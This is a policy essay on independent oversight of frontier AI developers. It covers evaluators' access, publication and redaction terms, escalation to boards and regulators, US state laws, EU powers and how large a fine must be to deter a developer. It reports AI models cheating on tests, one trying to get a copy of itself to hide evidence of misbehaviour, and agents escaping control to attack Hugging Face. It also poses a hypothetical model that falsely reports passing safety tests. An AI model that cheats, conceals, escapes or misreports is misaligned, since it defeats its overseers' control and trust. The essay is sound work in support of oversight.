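Developers' most serious objection is that monitors often need the same information competitors want. The way a company rewards a model during training can explain a dangerous behavior, but it may also be an important reason the model is better than its rivals. AI companies worry that evaluators could take such knowledge to a competitor, according to Reuters.

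Working inside the company reduces some of this risk. A remote evaluator needs credentials that attackers could steal, whereas the researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring used devices that "never left the premises". Charnock and colleagues describe similar precautions in other fields. When European Central Bank staff inspect a bank, they work in a lockable room and can read relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, lawyers examine an opponent's source code on secured computers, and the opponent logs each inspection.

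These measures cannot make people forget what they have learned, so cooling-off periods are useful here too. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under strict restrictions could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move directly to a rival. Sampling can also help, because a few training tasks may reveal a fault but would be of limited use in copying the whole programme.

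Security is a stronger reason to restrict some access. A detailed description of how to evade a developer's monitoring would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model that read it. Evaluators should test the monitoring on site and keep the details there. But a developer shouldn't be able to refuse the test, because attackers may find flaws in the monitoring whether or not the developer allows one.

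Companies also fear legal trouble. In one case Charnock and colleagues cite, a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its computer systems. OpenAI has particular reason for caution because California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control, ITPro reports. Evaluators' notes could become evidence in a case like this. Developers that volunteer for inspection may therefore run a risk that less open competitors avoid, which is a good argument for requiring access from all of them. The legal risk hardly justifies exempting any developer, since the notes would be most damaging to a company with something to hide.

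The demands on staff are modest for companies of this size. A developer has to vet evaluators, issue laptops, explain its systems and find time for interviews. It already does much of this for new employees, and a single liaison officer and a standard contract would reduce the rest. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented one such incident could save far more time than it used. The shortage of qualified evaluators will probably limit assessments more than the developers' own time.

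Other industries have accepted permanent inspectors despite similar objections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and federal examiners work continuously inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of resident bank examiners, according to UA.News.

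Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent for giving monitors the same access as employees. A federal rule requires plant operators to give inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. It also forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Nuclear plants also have secrets and dangers, so the rule shows that security need not prevent employee-like access or unannounced checks.

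The comparison makes the AI arrangements look stronger than they are. Nuclear and bank inspectors work for the government, and the companies they inspect cannot end the relationship. The inspectors also have detailed rules to check against, and a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI model. Two inspectors may be enough at a power plant whose equipment stays much the same for years, but a developer that keeps changing its agents' tools and permissions would need more inspectors for the same coverage.

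Inspectors can also miss a lot while working in the building. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of derivatives, although about 65 federal examiners were based at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its regular reports to them. The examiners had much more legal authority than METR has at Anthropic and more than ten times as many people, but they still relied on the bank's reports to alert them to problems. Monitors therefore need the right to take data directly from the systems that produce it.

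## Publishing findings: timing, redactions and the developer's reply

A monitor that takes data directly from a developer's systems may still be unable to publish what it finds. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control, and OpenAI then promised them "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have made concessions to some evaluators. A monitoring body should settle the terms of publication before it starts work, while it can still refuse the job.

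### Who sees the draft, and for how long

A developer needs to see a draft because it can spot factual errors and secrets that the monitor has missed. But its comments can also change how the report presents its findings. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but most readers judge how serious a finding is by the emphasis and tone.

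The polio board avoids the problem by sending out only finished reports, but it handles few secrets. A monitor of AI developers could accept written comments only on factual errors and proposed redactions, and publish a list of the resulting changes. The draft should go to engineers who know the systems, a lawyer and a security officer, but not to communications staff, who have no reason to see it early.

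Directors should receive the draft at the same time as managers, so that managers can't give them a milder version first. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered" communication with company boards. The company should also forbid anyone with an advance copy from trading in its shares, which will matter more once Anthropic completes its planned stock market listing.

Transluce's agreement gives OpenAI an advance copy, but the published terms do not say how long OpenAI may take to review it. Delays can be long. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August and announced the review at least seven weeks later. According to the dates in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR published a large study of Anthropic on 5 November, only a week after its work at the company ended. Ten working days should be enough for a developer to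 review a full report, and two for an urgent one. If the developer misses the deadline, the monitor should be free to publish. Otherwise, the developer could block a report by not answering.

### What the developer may remove

The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Intellectual property is the broadest of these grounds, because almost anything about how a company trains a model could help a competitor.

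The November study shows how much a company can remove on this ground. METR was estimating how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR reported that it had seen no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but readers could not check why. Infobae notes that METR itself admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

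Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day the study appeared. He wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, since publication could have increased the danger METR was describing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which reason decided any particular redaction.

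Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit will be hard to enforce, because nearly everything Apollo sees will be confidential and OpenAI will always have another reason to give. A more practical rule would require the developer to name a permitted ground for each redaction and offer a substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure. The monitor could then publish the number of redactions on each ground. After a year, when many training methods will have lost their commercial value, it could ask again to publish the redacted material.

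Leaving out a qualification can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found more detail in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have made this criticism, so monitors need the right to say whether a developer's public document fairly represents the private one.

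### Who settles disputes

Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions from METR, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, concluded that Anthropic will be unable to silence its evaluators because it has no veto. That is fair with regard to METR's conclusions, but Anthropic still decides how much of the evidence readers see.

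Transluce must first take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of OpenAI directors. If that fails, it can approach the Committee directly.

In both cases the company makes the final decision. A monitoring body could instead agree with the developer on an outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, before any dispute arises. The reviewer would read the disputed passage and decide within five working days whether it falls under a permitted ground.

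### How often reports appear

On 5 November METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The public learned of this disagreement 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

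A yearly report alone is too slow for a frontier developer. A monitoring body could publish a short update on every commitment each quarter, a full report once a year, and a special report within 30 days after a major release or serious incident. Fixed dates would also stop the body or the developer from timing a report to help or harm a product launch or share sale.

### When the developer must answer

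McCandlish's reply to METR was quick and fairly candid. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. But he had no obligation to reply, and it is difficult to hold Anthropic to the promise because he gave no date.

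British ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee by a fixed date, and a developer could accept a similar duty by contract. Within 30 days of publication, it would accept or reject each recommendation, naming the person responsible and a completion date for those it accepted and giving reasons for those it rejected. The monitor should publish its report without waiting for the reply, because otherwise the developer could delay the report by answering slowly. The monitor should then publish the reply in full beside the findings, even if the developer disputes them, because the developer may have had good reasons for its decisions. Anthropic, for example, may have had good reasons to think its models were still below the threshold.

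### The terms now in force

Reuters describes three levels of publication rights at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed different terms with each of its evaluators. The table compares these arrangements with the terms of METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| Arrangement | Does the evaluator need approval to publish? | What the company can remove | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
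| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, from OpenAI's communications and legal staff | Anything that depends on non-public information | An informal understanding limited the review to confidentiality |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anthropic can refuse approval | Narrow investigations only |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Redactions the evaluator can challenge publicly | More information than the first tier |
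| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined redactions METR can challenge publicly | Employee-like access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No published results on internal-only models; the Safety and Security Committee gets the full findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

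In June METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, and the published report was unflattering. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR rightly warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

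Anthropic's first tier leaves the company with similar control. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. But SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, so inexperience doesn't fully explain why SecureBio still needs approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. Setting an end date for the approval requirement would be better.

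METR's rights in the third tier are stronger than those it had for the November study. McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded programme, and its terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public. The heavy redactions in November are a reason for concern about how Anthropic uses such a right, but they do not show how it will act under the newer, narrower terms.

### One finding under three agreements

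Suppose evaluators discover that an unreleased model failed safety tests but told its developer it had passed. An employee then tells the evaluators that managers knew.

At Anthropic, METR could publish the finding about the model, because the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic might remove details of the tests, and METR could tell readers that it considered this unjustified. METR's November study discussed several unreleased models under codenames, which sets a precedent for naming them in some form. The terms Reuters describes contain no special rule on employees' statements, so METR could probably report that one employee said managers knew, though it should first look for a message or meeting note supporting the claim.

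Under its agreement, Transluce could tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but not what it had found about the model's behaviour. The claim about managers concerns the same test results, so Transluce would probably have to omit that too. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the full account and could act on it. If OpenAI later released the model, Transluce might be able to publish, but its announcement does not address this case. Even then, the public would learn of the problem only after the model was in use.

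Apollo could report that the model had misreported its results, because one of Apollo's two planned reports covers internal deployment and Apollo's published terms contain no ban like Transluce's. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts that prove the misreporting, and Apollo could then explain how their absence affects readers' ability to judge the finding.

The claim about managers would be harder for Apollo to publish. Apollo would need either an attestation, in which OpenAI, the organisation under suspicion, formally confirms that the statement is true, or independent proof, such as an email in which a manager acknowledged the failed tests. Without either, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions (thezvi reproduces the terms).

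Requests for attestation may also frighten staff. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an employee with that fear might not risk a statement that Apollo would have to take to OpenAI.

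Transluce's terms would be better if they gave it the right to publish one sentence saying that it had found a serious problem in an internal model and reported it to the Committee on a given date. This would expose no secrets, and journalists and legislators would know to ask OpenAI what the Committee had done about it.

### What a useful report contains

A report should begin by stating which commitments, models and dates the monitor examined and listing everything it asked for but did not get, as Transluce has promised for its OpenAI pilot. Without such a list, readers may assume that the monitor looked everywhere and found nothing.

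The monitor should then show what each conclusion rests on. In its November study, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where they were relying on trust. It also helps to separate the monitor's own tests from what the company supplied. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had little confidence in its own measurement, so it relied partly on test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader who saw only the verdict would think it more independent than it was.

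METR's handling of that measurement is a good example of how to report confidence. METR was estimating the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if attempts that involved cheating were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust. Publishing only one would have given a false impression of precision.

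Confidence statements can also keep readers from giving a striking number too much weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

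The report should also include disagreements among the monitors. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the November study supported its central estimate, but readers can't tell from this what the others thought. A board should let any member publish a short dissent with reasons, and record where the developer's own staff disagree with its conclusions. Readers can learn more from a four-to-three decision published with both arguments than from a compromise that all seven members could sign.

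Every report should also state what happened to earlier recommendations. Suppose a monitor recommended in March that staff review every serious alert within 24 hours, and the developer accepted this in April. A useful entry in the September report would say specifically that the monitor sent 20 test alerts in August, staff reviewed 14 in time, and the recommendation is therefore not yet met.

### Frank criticism and continued access

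METR and Redwood acknowledged that their Hugging Face report might deter developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents. This risk influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR described a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules.

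An evaluator that loses access to a company after publishing a highly damaging report cannot report on that company again, and other companies may refuse to let it in. If the evaluator has no legal right of entry, some restraint in tone may be worthwhile to keep its access to information.

So far, though, criticism has hurt evaluators less than they may have feared. OpenAI announced two further assessments by METR in November, after METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found flaws in the company's monitoring. METR stated in its November study that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and McCandlish still called the work a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. These cases are weak evidence because METR had already edited the tone of at least one report after a company's feedback, and both companies were under public pressure to give evaluators access.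 A developer could behave differently once that pressure fades.

Monitors can reduce the risk without softening their conclusions. They can use the same fixed labels for every developer, criticise particular decisions rather than people's motives, and make sure no factual claim surprises the developer. They should not trade a finding for future access, because readers could not tell that this had happened. If a monitor lets concern about developers' willingness to admit evaluators affect how it writes a report, it should at least say so, as METR and Redwood did.

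### When to warn privately first

Publishing some findings immediately would put people at risk. If a monitor discovers a way to switch off a developer's safeguards, publishing the method would help attackers before the developer could fix the fault. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days for a fix before it publishes the details.

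A monitor could use the same approach with a shorter deadline, perhaps 30 days, because developers can change their own internal systems faster than millions of customers can install an update. It should extend the deadline only if the developer shows that a repair is under way, and should test the repair before declaring the problem solved. If the method would still work against other developers, the monitor should warn them too, and publish that the weakness exists but not how to exploit it.

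When outsiders are already in danger, they need to be told as well as the developer. A monitor that saw agents breaking into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, should alert the developer within hours and make sure the victim also knows. The access agreement has to permit this in advance, because an evaluator bound by confidentiality could otherwise be sued for warning the victim.

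Most broken promises don't justify delaying publication beyond the normal comment period. For example, reporting that a developer released a model before finishing a promised test gives attackers no useful instructions. Embarrassment, a coming product launch or a falling share price should not count as a danger that justifies delay.

Private warnings can also become a way to hide bad news. Each quarterly update should therefore state how many warnings are still open, when each was issued and whether the developer has missed a deadline.

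## Deciding what follows when a commitment is broken

A developer that ignores a monitor's private deadline may face only a critical paragraph in the monitor's next report. The table lists six possible consequences, from mildest to most severe, and who could impose each on a frontier developer in early December 2026.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The monitor | The developer can usually remove confidential material |
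| A required public reply | The developer itself, by accepting the duty in a contract | No American law on frontier AI makes developers answer a monitor's recommendations |
| Escalation to the company's board | The monitor, if its agreement allows | Directors can decide to do nothing |
| Referral to a regulator | The monitor, if its confidentiality agreement allows | The regulator may lack the power or the will to act |
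| A fine | American courts, usually in a case brought by a state attorney general; the European Commission | Low caps in the state laws on frontier AI |
| An order to stop training or release | A court; the European Commission, for models on the EU market; the company's own directors | The state laws on frontier AI do not provide for it |

A monitor can impose only the mildest consequences by itself. Courts and regulators can impose much more serious ones, but they seldom have the monitor's access to the evidence, so the monitor has to be free to share its findings with them.

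### Escalation inside and outside the company

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the monitor first raise concerns with a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. The monitor would take serious or unresolved concerns to the directors or another oversight body, and exceptional ones to a government.

A senior employee can often get a technical fault fixed. In March, METR found a bug that left some of the work of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours without a formal escalation procedure. But Anthropic had to give up little to make that repair. When a finding ought to delay a profitable release, a safety officer may lack the authority to stop the release or may have reasons to play the finding down.

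Directors have the authority to halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it confirmed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee can do so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares, can choose most of the company's directors. Replacing directors takes time, though, so the Trust is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next week.

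Charnock and colleagues expect that escalation to governments will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because developers may refuse access to monitors who could report them. That worry is reasonable for ordinary disagreements, but it does not justify hiding crimes or immediate dangers. A monitor should decline to work for a developer that insists on keeping those secret.

A monitor may not need a special legal right to report such dangers. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, and Illinois plans a similar channel. The access agreement only has to state that its confidentiality terms do not prevent the monitor from using these channels.

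The agreement should also set deadlines. For example, the senior employee could have ten working days to answer a serious finding and the directors another ten, after which the monitor could take the finding to a named regulator. In an emergency, the monitor should tell all three at once. Charnock and colleagues leave open which findings are serious enough to escalate. Two sensible triggers would be a broken promise to test, contain or withhold a model, and a false statement to the monitor. The developer should have to supply evidence of any repair before the deadline.

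### What the state laws punish

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state with a law on frontier AI developers, after California and New York. The three laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
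|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

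Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a monitor that finds a violation has to persuade that office to act.

These laws legally require a developer to follow its framework, but the developer still writes that framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

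In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and the two disagreed about whether the framework required the safeguards for every model with high hacking ability or only for those that could also work alone for long periods. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A monitor that refers a breach to California may therefore hear nothing for months, and should keep reporting the commitment's status in the meantime.

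**The Illinois audit**

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance each year, which neither California nor New York does, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification. The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor will have to check whether they did.

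The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the law, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and requires it to describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets the redacted version, even though that office would have to prove a violation in court.

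The auditor can recommend improvements, but the text does not require the developer to respond to them. The audit also does not cover promises outside the statute, such as those in the White House Accord or Altman's pledge to admit evaluators. A monitoring body could track the auditor's recommendations and check the promises that the audit leaves out.

The reporting duty is also narrow. In the Illinois text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar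 attack.

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger law. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated by the governor cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban.

**Bills on auditors, and the threat of federal override**

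Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models have a defence against some injury lawsuits. As introduced, SB 813 would have rewarded good conduct instead of punishing broken promises. Developers might value the legal defence enough to look for the most lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

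Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these laws as an emerging patchwork, and avoiding a patchwork is the usual argument for a single national rule. A proposed ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its law seven months after the order.

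Congress could override all three laws. The Illinois Act lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of parts of the state's own rules, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A federal law that displaced the entire Act would remove this condition too. A monitoring body should therefore write the most important consequences of a breach into its own agreements as well.

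### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

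The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses them access risks a fine. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has a comparable legal right of access. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

If a company under investigation offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. This lesser-known provision is especially useful for enforcing commitments because it can turn a vague public promise into a specific duty that carries a fine if broken. A monitor could help by giving the Commission a precise version of the promise and the evidence needed to check it.

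The Commission's powers apply mainly to models on the European market, so they may not reach a model that a company trains and uses only inside its American offices. Breaking a voluntary promise is also not an offence in itself, so the Commission has to show that the company breached a duty in the Act. A company's failure to follow its own safety framework could be good evidence of such a breach. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

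### Broken promises as consumer deception

American consumer law can cover promises that the AI statutes leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy policies. Proving deception about AI safety could be harder, because a company might argue that how it tests unreleased models does not affect which chatbot its customers choose.

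The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive promise. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. The order also required outside assessments every two years. The one covering 2015 to 2017 judged Facebook's privacy controls effective, although the company had learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of users. The FTC had the power to impose a large penalty, but the assessor did not warn the agency in time.

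**California's lawsuit against OpenAI**

State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

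The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One possible reason is that those laws cover conduct outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. They also let the state ask for more than a fine. California wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These steps may persuade a judge that some of the requested orders are unnecessary, but they do not address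 the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, which depends on what the company said and knew before July.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. California had served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, an attorney general with subpoena powers got less from OpenAI than METR and Redwood did in six days on site.

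California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe at most $400,000 in total. But courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

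California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over model security and public safety (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). No court had yet ruled on the allegations. If California wins or settles, it could ask for a court-ordered outside monitor. Volkswagen had to accept one for three years after it cheated on emissions tests.

Other states have sued over ChatGPT itself. On 14 October eight attorneys general each alleged that OpenAI had marketed it as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Florida's similar suit, filed on 1 June, also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, so a case against an executive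 may influence managers more than a much larger penalty on the company.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has promised to finish a safety test before releasing a model, and the test needs another week. If G is the gain from releasing early, F is the fine and p is the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay, a company that cares only about money will break the promise when

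G > pF

The company's revenue is about $385 million a week. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, but with a 10% chance of paying it, the expected cost is only $60 million. The table compares this with the caps in state law and shows the effect of a monitor that raises the chance to 50%.

| Maximum fine | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 50% | Time the company needs to earn the fine |
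|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million (3% of revenue) | $60 million | $300 million | 11 days |
| $3 million (later violations in Illinois or New York) | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 79 minutes |
| $1 million (first violation, or any violation in California) | $100,000 | $500,000 | 26 minutes |

If releasing early gained the company $385 million, a $600 million fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay it were above 64%. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $3.85 billion, or 19% of yearly revenue. A single $3 million fine would be too small even if monitoring made it certain that the company would have to pay.

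However, a company that delays a new model by a week loses only the revenue the model would have added, because customers keep paying for its existing models. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it a week early would bring in about $38 million before costs. This is less than the expected European fine of $60 million, so the company would do better to finish the test. The European fine no longer deters early release if the new model would raise revenue by more than about 16%. The state caps are too low to deter it in either case.

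Releasing before a competitor may also gain a company more than a week's extra sales, by winning customers who stay for years or raising the price of shares it is about to sell. The European fine is based on the previous year's revenue, which favours fast-growing companies. If revenue has tripled since then, 3% of last year's figure is only 1% of this year's.

Three per cent is also a maximum, and regulators often impose less. Appeals can delay payment for years. But state penalties can add up. An Illinois court would have to find 201 violations before the total passed $600 million, which is unlikely for one missed test but conceivable for a safeguard that failed every day. Lost customers, resignations and private lawsuits could also cost more than the fine.

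The calculation omits harm to everyone outside the company. If skipping the test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company may never pay for most of it. Some managers also care about more than money and will keep an expensive promise because they believe in it. Others will break one for a bonus that is trivial to the company.

### Penalties that discourage promises and disclosure

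Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, as a critic says Anthropic did in its separate framework for California's law. Companies can also weaken a promise instead of breaking it. The Illinois text allows this if the developer publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

This objection is persuasive against relying only on promises that companies write themselves. A law can require every framework to include certain things, such as a test before release and a stated limit on risk, and punish companies that leave them out. Companies that break promises beyond this minimum could face milder treatment, perhaps a public finding and time to put things right before any fine. Cautious companies would then have less reason to remove their extra promises.

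Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting problems. After OpenAI told California how often it had lost control of its agents, Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Another developer might conclude that not counting such incidents is safer. But OpenAI gave the figure to an office already investigating the company, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI withheld most of the details, so this is not a clear case of punishing voluntary disclosure.

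A discount for honesty can help if it is large enough. Suppose a company that reports its own breach pays a fine reduced by a share d. Confessing costs (1 − d)F, while staying silent costs pF on average, so confession is cheaper only when

d > 1 − p

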